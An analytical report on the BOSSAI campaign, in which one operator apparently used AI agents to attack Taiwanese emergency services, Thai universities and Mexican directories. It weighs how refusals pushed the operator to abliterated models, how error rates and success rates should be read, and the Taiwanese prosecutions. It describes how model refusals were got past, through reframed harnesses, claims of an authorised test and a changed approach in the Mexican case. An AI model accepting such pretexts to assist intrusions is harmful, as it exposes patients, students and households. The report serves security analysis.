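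A provider can review all of an account's activity, which may show misuse that isn't evident from a single request. After studying the 832 accounts it had banned, Anthropic updated the programs that detect its highest-risk users. Such monitoring could in principle have detected the BOSSAI operator's coding work, but there is no public sign that any provider did.

### Whether the refusals forced the switch

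Acronis's explanation of the errors has four steps:

1. Commercial models refused to attack, so the operator had to use abliterated models.
2. Those models were less capable, and the machines that ran them were short of resources.
3. Weaker models made more mistakes.
4. The mistakes, together with the sheer amount of output, made more work for the operator.

The operator asked commercial models for help with attacks and met refusals, so he or she evidently would have liked to use them. But Acronis overstates the case when it writes that the operator "was forced" to turn elsewhere. Check Point found users of criminal forums recommending self-hosted models because no provider can monitor them, and the BOSSAI operator may have valued that too. It would help to know whether the refusals came first, or whether some of the attacking agents had run on abliterated models from the start.

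Refusals also depend on more than the model. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), AI agents and ten human professionals tested a university's network of about 8,000 machines, with the university's permission. Two of the agent programs, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task and found nothing. The team's own program, ARTEMIS, ran on the same models and had no refusals in either of its trials. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the surrounding software and the way it presented the task.

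So a refusal in one setting is poor evidence of what the same model would do in another. The BOSSAI operator met refusals when using particular programs and wording. A more persistent attacker might have had a different result, as some did.

### How weak the local models were

Acronis calls the abliterated models "less effective and resource constrained", which describes one problem with the model and another with the machine it runs on. A few graphics processors can hold only a fairly small model, and limited memory also restricts how much text the model can take in at once. If a scan produces more than that, the harness has to cut or summarise the output, which may remove the one useful line.

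Removing a model's refusals makes it attempt the task but doesn't make it any better at hacking. The operator had to choose between capable models that mostly declined to attack and less capable ones that would attack anything.

Open models are not necessarily weak. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* reports that the July attackers who cracked 85 Taiwanese government accounts used eight open-source models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites researchers who say that China's open models are narrowing the gap with American ones. The attackers reportedly told their model that it was taking part in an authorised test, which suggests that at least one model they used had its refusals intact.

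The July case therefore weakens any general claim that attackers must accept bad results if they don't use the leading commercial models. It does less to weaken Acronis's narrower claim about this operator's models on this operator's machines, which is plausible. Acronis could get better evidence by using the prompts it has to compare the models on the same tasks in a laboratory.

### The errors Acronis reported

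The most alarming false finding concerned Taiwan's national disaster-response center. A scanning tool wrongly reported a critical flaw in the center's Apache software, a widely used program for running websites. The reported flaw, remote code execution, would let an outsider run programs of their choice on the center's machine. Such a flaw might let an attacker read the center's data or shut down its website.

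False reports of this kind are an old problem and can occur without a language model. Scanners often infer a flaw from the version number a server displays, which can mislead them because some vendors patch software without changing the number. It is unclear whether that happened here, but The Hacker News attributes the report to a scanning tool, so the report is weak evidence about the abliterated models.

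The same difficulty affects the best-known figure in this part of Acronis's findings, that more than half of the high- and critical-severity findings from one penetration-testing tool were false positives. Lagonsin does not name the tool or give the total number of such findings. If the tool was one of the agentic platforms, the false positives may have come from the model, the platform's instructions or the ordinary scanners it ran. If it was an ordinary scanner, the abliterated models had little to do with the false positives, although a better model might have rejected more of them.

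A severity rating describes how bad a weakness would be if it were real, not how likely it is to be real, so a tool can rate an imaginary flaw as critical. This matters because an operator with too much to read would naturally start with the findings rated critical.

Two other errors are more clearly the models' own. Some agents hallucinated weaknesses, describing flaws for which they had no evidence. Others misread failed tests as successes. For example, an agent might send a website a request that should produce an error if a weakness is present. If the site returned an error page because the request was malformed, the agent could wrongly report the weakness as confirmed, even though the tool had worked properly and its output was accurate.

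*Agentic Security* (2026) describes a similar mistake in testing AI models. A program tried to make a model produce forbidden text, scored the answers automatically, and reported many successes. When people read the answers, they found that most were refusals that quoted the forbidden phrase, and the scorer had reacted to the phrase.

Without the owners' permission, Acronis could not lawfully have attacked the organisations to check whether a finding was false, so it presumably relied partly on the stored test results. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) explains why false findings are hard to identify. It proposes evaluating AI penetration-testing agents by comparing each weakness they report with a list of known ones. Nobody knows every weakness in a realistic system, so a finding that isn't on the list may still be real. The paper therefore recommends that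 experts periodically review unmatched findings and add the genuine ones to the list. If Acronis counted unconfirmed findings as false, its figure of "more than half" may be somewhat too high.

### Whether a better model would have made fewer errors

An obvious objection to Acronis's third step is that any model would have made many mistakes if an operator had aimed it at hundreds of organisations. *Agentic Security* has a formula that helps to test this. It gives the share of positive reports that are true, which statisticians call precision:

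precision = πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ)

Here π is the share of tests in which the weakness exists, η is the chance that the tool reports a weakness that exists, and φ is the chance that it reports one that doesn't. For the automatic scorers in the paper, η was roughly 0.9 and φ roughly 0.3. If one attempt in ten had succeeded, only a quarter of the reported successes would have been true.

Acronis's figure of more than half false findings does not by itself prove that a model is bad, because even a much better tool can produce a similar figure. In a hypothetical example, an agent runs 1,000 tests, and the weakness is present in 50 of them. The agent reports 45 of those 50 and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other 950, which makes about 48 false reports. More than half of its findings are then false, although it was right about 95% of the systems that had no weakness.

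A better model would still help. If it halved the false alarms in this example, about a third of the findings would be false.

Running more tests produces more errors, but it doesn't by itself explain why a high share of findings is wrong. If the operator ran ten times as many tests on similar systems, there would be ten times as many false reports and ten times as many true ones, so the false share would stay the same. That share would rise if the extra systems were better protected, because a smaller proportion of tests would involve a real weakness. The amount of text in one conversation is a separate problem. Acronis notes that weaker models may be especially prone to hallucinate when they handle large quantities of data, so long conversations can add to a weak model's errors.

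The study by Lin and colleagues offers a rough comparison with commercial models. The table leaves out the programs that found nothing.

| Tester | Findings submitted | Share valid |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% |
| Ten human professionals, combined | 71 | 97% |

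In total, 14 of the agents' 41 findings (about a third) were invalid, compared with two of the humans' 71. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no false findings. The agents used some of the best models available in mid-2025, and ARTEMIS had a component meant to remove findings it could not reproduce. The rival explanation is therefore at least partly right, because capable commercial models also reported many weaknesses that did not exist.

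The table also partly supports Acronis. ARTEMIS did better with a mix of models than with GPT-5 alone, which suggests that the choice of model matters. But each setup had only 11 findings, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Between 55% and 80% of GPT-5's findings were valid, depending on the program running it, so that program may matter as much as the model.

None of these percentages is directly comparable with Acronis's. Lin and colleagues counted everything that a tester submitted, while Acronis's figure covers the more serious findings of one tool. The commercial models of autumn 2026 are also much stronger than those in the study, so losing access to them probably hurt BOSSAI's operator more than the table suggests. Conde and colleagues also caution that one run of an agent rarely represents its usual performance, because a small difference early on can change what it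 does later. They recommend repeating runs and reporting how much the results vary, but BOSSAI's records don't come from a designed experiment.

Commercial models also make the opposite mistake of dismissing real weaknesses. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) tested how well AI agents can discard false alarms from programs that inspect source code. Its best combination, which used Claude Sonnet 4, wrongly dismissed 314 of 1,411 real weaknesses, or about 22%. It missed about 1% of the SQL injection weaknesses but more than 84% of those involving weak hashing, an outdated way of scrambling data such as passwords. BOSSAI's agents had a harder task because they normally saw their targets only from outside, without the source code.

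Most likely, weak models made BOSSAI's errors worse, and the errors went uncaught because the system had no reliable check. By contrast, the July attackers' software tested its findings before using them. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, lists "exploit validation workflows" among the AI methods of UAT-10147, a financially motivated group.

### Too much output for one person

The fourth step of Acronis's argument is the most convincing, and it would hold even if the third were wrong. The agents already produced too many reports for one person to handle, and that person had to read them regardless of whether the errors came from the model, the harness or a scanner.

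False findings take up a disproportionate share of that work. If more than half of the serious findings are false, the operator has to check more than two, on average, to find a real one. A real weakness may also be quicker to confirm than a false one is to rule out, because one successful attempt proves that it exists. After a failed attempt, a determined attacker will try again, since the weakness may be imaginary or the attempt may have been clumsy. If the weakness is imaginary, the abliterated models would then generate more text about it.

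Defenders have the same problem. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of research on such agents, warns that a high false-positive rate can overload analysts. It also distinguishes between how trustworthy a system's reported findings are and what share of real problems it misses. Missed problems are harder to see in a case like BOSSAI's, because although Acronis could recognise that agents had missed some targets, a weakness that no agent noticed would leave no entry in the files. The operator may have lost more from missed weaknesses than from false ones.

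BOSSAI's operator could cope with overload by ignoring most of the output, so a tool that is wrong more than half the time can still be dangerous. A company that overlooks one real weakness may lose its data, but an attacker with hundreds of targets can overlook many and still steal from a few, as the confirmed breaches show BOSSAI's operator did.

### The untested authorisation letter

Acronis says it is "not clear" how the models would have reacted to a fake engagement letter. Several models declined when they received no proof, but the operator never supplied any, so the records don't show whether a false document would have ended the refusals.

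A model in an ordinary conversation cannot normally verify a letter of authorisation by telephoning the client or confirming that the person who signed it has authority over the systems. Asking for proof may therefore deter people who are careless or unwilling to lie, but do less to stop someone prepared to forge a document. The July attackers reportedly claimed to be running an authorised test, which suggests that false assurances can work with at least some models.

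A provider can check users better outside the conversation, for example by verifying a security company's identity before giving it fuller access. Criminals then have a reason to try to get around these checks. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), some groups have sought restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and programmes for trusted users. One Russian-speaking group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

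Stricter models also hinder honest users. In *The safety penalty*, on Cisco Talos's blog, Bianco (2026) argues that increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams responding to live attacks, while attackers face no such limits. The refusals in Lin and colleagues' study are a small example, because the study had the university's permission. Verified access could ease this problem, but training models to refuse more often would make it worse.

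### Criminals who did get help

Check Point describes a case that also began with a refusal but ended differently from BOSSAI. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one person used Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Claude initially refused requests that it correctly identified as offensive, but it helped with the intrusions after the attacker changed approach. Records recovered from the attacker's servers contain 1,088 prompts, which led AI to carry out 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. The breaches affected tax records, civil registry data and patient files.

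The Mexican case is strong evidence against reading BOSSAI as proof that commercial models will not help attackers. Both cases involved a single operator whom models refused at first, and in both, researchers had material from the attacker's own machines. The Mexican case shows that a refusal can be a temporary obstacle, but it does not contradict what Acronis found, because the two operators worked differently and may have used different models.

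Anthropic reported several more cases from December 2025 to August 2026. A group of Chinese-speaking operators used Claude against roughly 50 organisations and took personal data from at least one of them. A suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters collected login tokens from more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A French-speaking activist used stolen AI access to run a month-long campaign against political organisations. The attackers used versions of Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

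Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which it says have additional safeguards. This may suggest that stronger safeguards work, but Anthropic may also have missed some activity, and attackers may have had less access to those models or found older ones good enough.

These sources don't show how often commercial models refuse criminals. Anthropic says it chose notable cases that "aren't typical misuse", and an attacker who gave up after a refusal would be unlikely to appear among them. Acronis examined only one operator, who did turn to other models. A fair estimate would require counting malicious requests across many users, including those who got what they wanted without anyone noticing.

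Refusals seem to have made BOSSAI's attacks harder to run, but they also helped push the operator towards models that no company could monitor. All the operations in Check Point's digest came to light through an attacker's carelessness or a model provider's monitoring, rather than the victims' own defences. The BOSSAI operator's carelessness also exposed its attacks, because it left a server unprotected.

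## What was targeted, exposed, accessed and taken

Despite their errors, BOSSAI's agents copied data from Taipei's emergency dispatch system, a Taiwanese lending firm and three universities in Thailand. They also got into a database at a company that supplies dispatch technology, and found a platform where anyone could open patient records. In Mexico, the operator compiled a large directory of home telephone numbers, perhaps without breaking into anything. When the researchers looked, the agents had only scanned or queued most of the other organisations.

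The table combines the accounts of The Hacker News, Lagonsin and Reyes. For each target, it lists the most serious harm that those accounts support.

| Place | Target | Weakness | Highest confirmed degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Taipei's 119 dispatch system | Not specified; data came through the API | Exfiltrated |
| Taiwan | Lending firm | SQL injection | Exfiltrated |
| Taiwan | Fire-dispatch technology vendor | Default password | Accessed |
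| Taiwan | Taipei fire department's patient platform | Missing login | Exposed; accounts differ on theft |
| Taiwan | Emergency management information system | Publicly readable key | Exposed (login-session data only) |
| Taiwan | National disaster-response center | None (false positive) | Targeted |
| Taiwan | National fire agency's login portal | None found; agents guessed passwords | Targeted |
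| Taiwan | Fire departments in five cities | None confirmed | Targeted |
| Thailand | Three universities | SQL injection | Exfiltrated |
| Thailand | Two more universities | SQL injection | Targeted; weakness confirmed |
| Thailand | 40 other institutions | None confirmed | Targeted |
| Mexico | Directory of about 206,800 home numbers | None reported | Compiled; no confirmed breach |
| Mexico | Directory website, about 124,000 records | None reported | Scraped; no confirmed breach |
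| At least eight other countries | Various organisations | None confirmed | Targeted |

"Targeted" here means nobody has confirmed anything worse. The operator may have got further in an attack that left no trace on the server, or after the researchers stopped watching.

### Emergency services in Taiwan

The operator targeted Taiwan far more heavily than any other country. The most serious confirmed harm there was that the agents copied records of calls to the 119 emergency line in seven of Taipei's 12 districts, including locations down to the street. It is unclear how many call records the agents copied, or why the other five districts are missing.

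These case records did not track ambulances live, as The Hacker News points out, but they could still have been up to date. If the system creates a record when a call comes in, a program that requests the latest records every few minutes will receive records of new emergencies soon after they begin. How useful the data were depends heavily on whether BOSSAI's agents did this or copied the records only once.

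According to a Taoyuan police precinct's account in 報新聞's *駭入消防救護系統、截聽派遣無線電搶喪葬生意 中壢警溯源再逮4人2人羈押* (2026), the suspects in the ambulance-data case obtained real-time dispatch data with the time, place and type of each call. This is compatible with The Hacker News's statement that the Taipei records were not live tracking, because the police are describing calls and The Hacker News is describing vehicle positions. A funeral business trying to reach a family before its competitors needs to hear about the call within minutes, but has little use for the ambulance's position.

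But the police account cannot fill the gaps in the Taipei findings, because it concerns different systems. The police and 張 both name the systems of the National Fire Agency and Taoyuan's fire department, whereas Acronis confirmed the copying of dispatch records only in Taipei.

At the dispatch technology vendor, an agent used a default password to log in to a database's administration page, which gave it access to at least 18 tables. The agents also tried to install a program that would have let the operator control the vendor's server remotely, but failed. Neither The Hacker News nor Reyes reports what the tables contained or whether the agents copied any of them, so this report classes them as accessed rather than taken.

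The vendor could still be one of the more important victims. A company that builds dispatch systems may store its customers' data or the passwords that connect its software to their systems, so a break-in could put several fire departments at risk. But the database may have held only test entries. The number of tables, 18, does not show which is the case, because even a small program can use that many.

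The agents achieved less against the other emergency targets. On the website of an emergency management information system, they found a publicly readable secret key that they could use to read login session data, including an administrator's identity. That identity alone does not let an attacker log in as the administrator, and the researchers did not confirm a compromise. The agents also tried to guess passwords at the national fire agency, but the researchers did not confirm any access there.

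In five cities, the agents only scanned to identify the software on fire departments' systems. This was the mildest targeting in the case. Programs scan every machine on the internet many times a day, so a fire department that found this scan in its logs would have had little reason to treat it as an emergency.

### Exposed or stolen patient data

The Taipei fire department's patient platform held data from 2018, including ECG readings (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and video from ambulances. Lagonsin says it also held patients' vital signs. The platform had no login, so anyone who found the address could open the records.

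Acronis writes in its summary that breaches at universities and emergency services led to "confirmed data exfiltration of medical data and PII" (personally identifiable information). The Hacker News noticed that Acronis's detailed account of the platform describes the records only as exposed. Lagonsin's article lists emergency patient care records among the confirmed thefts, but later says the platform exposed them.

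*One Hacker Used 12 AI Agents to Target Taiwan's Emergency Services* (Cerrudo, 2026) describes BOSSAI as a system that "exposed Taiwan emergency records", which can cause confusion because this report uses "exposed" differently. In the sense used here, whoever set up the platform without a login exposed the patient records, and the agents found them already exposed.

Acronis's two statements could both be true if "medical data" is a loose description of the dispatch records, which the agents did copy. A response type can reveal that someone at a certain address had a cardiac arrest, which is medical information. Lagonsin's list counts against this reading because it names patient care records and dispatch data separately, although Lagonsin may have been interpreting the same ambiguous summary.

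Another possible explanation is that the patient data was saved incidentally. If an agent opened a patient record, the harness would probably have added some of its text to the conversation stored on the server, whether or not the operator wanted it. Acronis could then have found real patient data among the files and called this exfiltration, even if an agent had only viewed a few records while checking the page. The ambulance videos are less likely to have been saved this way, because an agent working with text has no reason to save a video unless its task calls for one.

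The summary may also be wrong. Someone condensing a dozen incidents into one sentence could easily have written "exfiltrated" instead of "exposed". Until Acronis clarifies whether anything was stolen, only the exposure is confirmed.

The difference matters less to the patients than it may seem, because others may have opened the records before BOSSAI's agents did. The fire department might be able to check this in the platform's access logs, if any exist. Logs from the relevant dates could also show how much data the operator's machines downloaded, without help from Acronis.

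Records from 2018 remain sensitive for the people in them, but they would be useless to a funeral business looking for new customers. If the operator wanted to sell news of recent deaths, the dispatch records were the valuable find, and the operator came across the patient platform while looking for them.

### The lending firm and the Thai universities

At the Taiwanese lending firm, the agents used SQL injection to copy information from a table of accounts. Lagonsin reports 16 confirmed injection points, or places on the site where the technique works, but these amount to one breach. Programmers tend to build queries the same way throughout a site, so the same flaw can appear in many places, and an attacker needs only one of them.

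Lagonsin also mentions a mobile payment process that let users register a card with the wrong security code. The flaw could help someone use stolen card numbers, but Lagonsin reports no fraud and does not name the company. These reports confirm no thefts from the other financial targets in Taiwan, which included banks.

The campaign in Thailand concentrated on universities. springnews' *BOSSAI แฮกเกอร์คุม AI 12 ตัวโจมตีทั่วโลก* (2026) describes the 489 potential targets there as connection points or subsystems, about 11 for each of the 45 institutions. A large university may have separate websites for its library, admissions office and each faculty, often with different people maintaining them.

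The agents used SQL injection to copy data from three of the universities. They took an administrator table with 2,563 rows from one and information about students from the others. The number of rows is only a rough guide to the number of people affected, because a university is unlikely to have that many people running its computer systems. The table may have included ordinary staff, former employees or test accounts. The risk also depends on whether the table contained passwords, and in what form, because an attacker could use working administrator passwords to get much further into a university's systems.

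Two more universities had confirmed injection points but no confirmed theft. To confirm an injection point, an agent has to get the database to react to a command it should never have received. This goes further than scanning a website from outside but does not involve reading the database's contents, so the two cases do not fit neatly into the four degrees of harm. According to springnews, researchers had not yet established whether data had left these universities.

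The springnews article draws on a post by Thailand's national cyber agency. The agency's figures match Acronis's, and springnews attributes the confirmed thefts to the researchers' analysis. The post suggests that Thai authorities took the findings seriously, but it is not independent evidence that the thefts happened.

### Whether the Mexican directory was a breach

In Mexico, the operator mainly collected personal data about households in bulk. Lagonsin reports that the resulting directory held about 206,800 telephone records from several cities and affluent neighbourhoods, including names, addresses and postal codes. The operator scraped roughly 124,000 more records from a directory site, using a program to open its pages and save their contents.

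The sources Reyes names for the 206,800 records (government statistics, postal code lists and telecoms authority data) sound public, but they explain only part of what the directory contained. The operator could have identified wealthy neighbourhoods from government statistics, which usually describe areas rather than named people, and taken postal codes from the lists. A telecoms regulator typically publishes which blocks of numbers belong to which places and companies. None of these sources would normally show who lives at an address or what their phone number is.

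Unless one of these sources was unusually detailed, the names and individual numbers came from somewhere else, most likely an ordinary telephone directory. Acronis lists phone directories among the targets, and the operator was scraping a directory site. Collecting the numbers from a publicly searchable directory would not have required a break-in, whereas taking them from the telecoms authority's non-public records would have been a theft like those in Thailand. Neither Lagonsin nor Reyes describes a break-in at the authority, so the evidence favours public sources.

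The word "exfiltrated" is better reserved for data that the attacker had no right to reach, because otherwise copying a public phone listing could count as a breach. Scraping public pages can still violate a website's terms or a country's privacy law. The Hacker News writes that the agents "collected" data or accessed systems in three countries, and "collected" is the better word for Mexico. On the published evidence, only Taiwan and Thailand had breaches in the narrower sense.

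Acronis's summary is consistent with this, as it places the confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services and does not mention Mexico. But the omission is weak evidence, because the summary also leaves out the lending firm in Taiwan.

The directory could still enable harm. The operator had a list of households in wealthy neighbourhoods, with a name, an address and a phone number for each, which would be very useful for telephone fraud. The danger comes from compiling the data, since a person who looks up a neighbour in a public directory learns only one number. The organisations that published parts of the data may have done nothing wrong.

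The directory also makes the number of records a misleading measure of BOSSAI. The two Mexican collections contain about 330,800 records if they do not overlap, while the largest university table with a published size has 2,563 rows. A total would consist mostly of phone listings, even though a few hundred dispatch records from Taipei could do more damage.

### Success rates

Rough estimates of BOSSAI's success rate based on the published figures vary widely, depending on which organisations are included in the denominator.

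| Measure | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Thai institutions that lost data | 3 of 45 | About 7% |
| Thai institutions that lost data or had a confirmed weakness | 5 of 45 | About 11% |
| All organisations reached, if "hundreds" means 200 or more | About 10 of at least 200 | At most 5% |
| Emergency targets in Taiwan that gave the agents some access to data | 4 of 11 | About 36% |
| Organisations reached among those the agents attacked | About 10 of 25 | About 40% |

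The Thai rates are based on the firmest numbers, but they are a fair measure of the agents' success only if the agents seriously attacked all 45 institutions. springnews reports that the operator scanned all of them, while The Hacker News writes only that the agents selected targets there. Lagonsin adds that the operator prioritized the universities that looked most vulnerable. If the agents had seriously attacked only 15 institutions by the time the researchers looked, their success rate for theft would have been 20% rather than 7%. One theft more or fewer would also have changed the 7% to 9% or 4%.

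The 5% figure for the whole campaign depends on how many organisations "hundreds" means. With 500 organisations, it would fall to 2%. With fewer than 200, it would rise above 5%. The real number could be that low if Acronis counted some of the 489 Thai systems as separate organisations. It probably didn't, since it refers to organisations, but a precise count would remove the doubt.

The numerator of ten is uncertain too. The named cases include five confirmed thefts, at the dispatch system, the lending firm and three universities. Adding the vendor and the patient platform makes seven. The Mexican directory site and the two Thai universities with a confirmed weakness could bring the count to ten, but this is a guess, and the ten may include organisations that the press accounts leave out. Counting only the five confirmed thefts would halve the rate, to at most 2.5%.

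The emergency-services rate counts the five cities' fire departments separately, along with the six other targets in the table. The agents gained some access to data at four of these 11 targets: the dispatch system, the patient platform, the vendor and the emergency management system. They could read only login-session data at the emergency management system, and the rate would be about 27% if that were not counted as access. Taipei's fire department may be responsible for two of the four, so the rate is better read as a share of systems than of organisations.

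The highest figure comes from Reyes, who reports that the operator attacked about 15 organisations without a confirmed break-in, in addition to the roughly ten reached. The agents had therefore gone beyond scanning or queuing at only about 25 organisations, and they reached about 40% of those, which is far higher than 5%. But the operator had presumably chosen many of the 25 because a scan had already suggested a weakness, and the ten may include organisations whose data could be collected without an attack.

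The 5% rate describes how likely an organisation on the operator's lists was to suffer harm. The 40% rate better reflects what the agents could do once they started an attack. Both rates come from a campaign that was still running when the researchers observed it, so the final share of victims may have been higher.

A low success rate is less reassuring when each attempt takes little effort. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success against each organisation, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 18% for ten attempts and about 98% for 200. Real outcomes are not independent, because many organisations run the same software, but the example shows how an attacker who usually fails can be almost certain to harm at least one organisation.

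### Reach without sophistication

Reyes notes that the successful attacks relied on default credentials, exposed endpoints and SQL injection, and that none required a new technique. This is the strongest argument for Acronis's view that AI gives one person more reach without necessarily making that person more sophisticated, and it supports the point about sophistication fairly well.

Easy break-ins alone are poor evidence of limited skill, because an attacker who can get in with a default password has no reason to try anything harder. The agents' failures are better evidence. They could log in at the dispatch vendor but could not plant a program on its server. They found a key at the emergency management system but failed to gain access with it. At the national fire agency, they resorted to guessing passwords.

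The advice that followed was equally conventional. Thailand's computer emergency team recommended regular checks of websites and APIs, prompt repairs, an additional login step, limited access rights, log monitoring and emergency drills, according to springnews. In Taiwan, the Taoyuan fire department said it would watch for unusual logins, install software that detects suspicious activity on its machines, and commission regular penetration tests, 張 reports. All these measures were available before AI agents existed, and they would probably have stopped most of BOSSAI's known successes.

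The point about this operator does not extend to AI attacks in general. The July attack on Taiwan's government, which Liu reported, went much deeper into its target than BOSSAI is known to have gone anywhere. Acronis allows for such cases with the word "necessarily". Neither case shows what the people behind it could have done without AI, so neither shows how much sophistication the agents added.

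The claim about reach is hard to test because compiling a list of hundreds of targets does not require AI. The operator used search tools to find the Thai universities, and ordinary scanners have long been able to check thousands of machines. Automated SQL injection testing tools are also much older than AI agents.

For each target, agents can read the scan results, decide which matter, adapt the next test to the website and try again when it fails. Doing this work by hand used to limit a lone attacker to a handful of organisations at a time. The roughly 25 organisations that the agents attacked are therefore a better measure of BOSSAI's reach than the hundreds it scanned or queued.

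Whether 25 organisations is a lot depends on how long the attacks took. If they all fell within the 12 days that the researchers watched, the agents attacked about two organisations a day, which would be hard for one person to match by hand while also maintaining the servers. If they were spread over the seven months since April, when Taiwan's authorities say the attacks began, the pace was less than one a week, which a skilled attacker could manage without agents. Acronis could settle this by publishing each attack's start date.

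## One operator or three suspects

Acronis attributes the whole campaign to one person. Its summary says the unit "identified a single operator", and its introduction places "a lone operator" in Taiwan. The Hacker News reports that the team has high confidence that the operator worked alone and is in Hualien City, which has about 100,000 inhabitants and is on Taiwan's east coast.

Acronis is less confident about the motive. It found no clear affiliation and only presumes that the operator wanted money. The targets fit that guess reasonably well, since banks, lenders, online shops and gambling sites hold money or payment details, and a list of wealthy households is useful for fraud. Military systems fit it less well, but someone trying to get in anywhere may have included them too. A government spy would probably have kept to a narrower set of targets.

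Several of the published findings support a single operator. The server held one person's command history, one person pasted reports from agent to agent by hand, and the agents produced more text than one reader could handle. But these findings would also fit a group in which one person did the typing and the others never logged in.

The location needs separate evidence, because an internet address normally reveals only a provider and a rough area, and the databases that match addresses to towns are often wrong. Acronis's high confidence about one small city suggests that it had better evidence, such as personal details in the files or an account registered there.

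### What "one attacker" can mean

"One attacker" can mean that one person typed the instructions, that one person was responsible for the attacks, or that one person profited from them. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, one person could type the instructions while someone else chooses the targets and a third person profits.

The files from the server are mainly evidence of who typed the instructions. They are weaker evidence of who was responsible, because a partner could suggest a target by phone and the files would show only the operator entering it. The server may also hold no record of profits if customers pay in cash or by bank transfer. Acronis could therefore be right that one person ran the agents but wrong to call that person "lone".

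Taiwan's investigators started with a man who allegedly used the stolen data and worked back towards the people who had obtained it.

### From a quarrel over a funeral to a hacking case

The case began on 2 September 2026 in Taoyuan. As 詹 reports, a bereaved family and a funeral operator got into a heated argument, and the police who responded searched a man surnamed Su. They found a vape cartridge containing etomidate, an anaesthetic that Taiwan controls as an illegal drug, and arrested him.

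The Zhongli police precinct also suspects Su of fraud, according to its account published by 報新聞. He allegedly approached families in the name of an unregistered funeral company, told them a public agency had assigned him to help, charged high fees and did not deliver what he promised. The police also wanted to know how he kept learning of deaths so quickly.

A prosecutor in Taoyuan formed a task force of local police and two units of the Taiwanese Ministry of Justice's Investigation Bureau, one of which specialises in computer security. The investigators compared unusual connections to the dispatch systems with records of internet use and other digital evidence. According to 報新聞, this led them to three men with IT backgrounds, surnamed Chang, Lin and Li, whom they suspect of working with Su to break into the systems of the National Fire Agency and Taoyuan's fire department.

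They also found a second source of information that did not involve AI. A dealer in used radio equipment, surnamed Yang, had allegedly sold Su a radio programmed with the fire service's channels so that Su could hear ambulance crews being sent out. Su could have learned of a death from the radio, the stolen data or both, which makes it harder to say how much BOSSAI contributed to any particular visit to a family.

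In November the task force searched homes in Hualien, Kaohsiung and Taoyuan. The Investigation Bureau announced the case on 16 November. According to 張's report of the Bureau's statement, the three suspects used rented servers abroad as a stepping stone and set up an automated attack system named BOSSAI. From April, they allegedly used its agents against central and local dispatch systems and sold the resulting data on out-of-hospital cardiac arrests (OHCA) to funeral businesses.

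A court ordered Chang and Lin held in pre-trial detention without outside contact. It refused to detain Yang, and prosecutors released Li on bail of NT$137,000. The police referred the case to prosecutors on suspicion of offences under the Telecommunications Act, the computer-crime provisions of the Criminal Code and the Personal Data Protection Act. Radar Digital points out that the measures so far are precautionary and that nobody has been convicted.

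Li's release is weak evidence about his role. Courts and prosecutors partly base detention on whether a suspect might flee, destroy evidence or coordinate a story with others, so someone with a central role can get bail while a minor participant stays in custody.

### Where the official accounts differ

The official accounts disagree on the dates of the searches. The Bureau says eight teams searched on 12 and 13 November, while the Zhongli police say searches and arrests took place on 10 and 12 November. Perhaps the police acted first against Yang, the radio dealer, and the Bureau counted only the searches connected with the hacking. The accounts don't rule this out, but neither gives the date of any particular arrest.

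The headcounts are easier to reconcile. The Bureau counts three alleged hackers, while the police count four arrests because they include Yang. The police also questioned two witnesses. 三立新聞網's *總是快一步！無照殯葬勾駭客集團 入侵救護系統「即時搶屍」詐財不辦事* (2026) and 台灣大紀元's *駭客竊資售殯葬業者 兩駭客遭羈押* (2026) both report two hackers in detention, but the prosecutors' spokesperson told 詹 that the court had approved detention for three of four people.

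The prosecutors' figure makes sense if it includes Su. Prosecutors would then have asked the court to detain Su, Chang, Lin and Yang, and the court would have agreed to detain all but Yang. The figure would not count Li, because prosecutors set his bail themselves. 詹 lists Su among those in detention, which supports this reading.

More importantly, the two accounts differ on who was in charge. 詹 writes that Su had been conspiring with the hackers since April because he wanted to beat his competitors. The Bureau's statement puts the hackers first, describing them as a group that broke into the systems and sold what it found. If Su started the scheme, he may bear much of the responsibility for the attacks on the fire services, even if he never used BOSSAI himself. He may instead have been one of several customers if the hackers started it.

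Taoyuan's fire department told 詹 that, besides changing how its system connects to others and adding the monitoring already described, it would regularly change its encryption settings to stop hackers from intercepting its communications. This would help against listeners with modified radios, while the changes to the connections address data theft.

### What a funeral business gains from a dispatch record

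Most people whose hearts stop outside a hospital die, and their relatives usually need a funeral company within hours. Many will have no company in mind, so the first to arrive has a large advantage, especially if its representative claims the authorities sent him, as Su allegedly did.

An OHCA record suits this because it gives both the type of emergency and an address. It also exists before anyone knows the outcome, so a business that acts on every such record will sometimes arrive while the crew is still trying to save the patient.

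Funeral businesses in Taiwan were buying this kind of information before BOSSAI. The Control Yuan (監察院), which investigates government misconduct in Taiwan, looked into a squad leader and ten other firefighters in New Taipei. Between September 2021 and July 2024, they allegedly gave three funeral businesses details of emergencies and deaths that they saw on duty, or passwords for the ambulance records system. Prosecutors charged people in the case with corruption. The Control Yuan also examined funeral businesses that had hired hackers or bought radios programmed with police and fire channels.

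The hacking in that inquiry resembles the BOSSAI case more closely. In *調查局偵破殯葬業者夥同駭客長期竊取消防局救護即時資訊案* (2025), the Investigation Bureau (法務部調查局) announced that a suspect surnamed Pan had admitted breaking into the Kaohsiung fire department's dispatch systems for several funeral businesses. It said the intrusions lasted more than four years and gave access to real-time information on cases in 21 of Taiwan's cities and counties.

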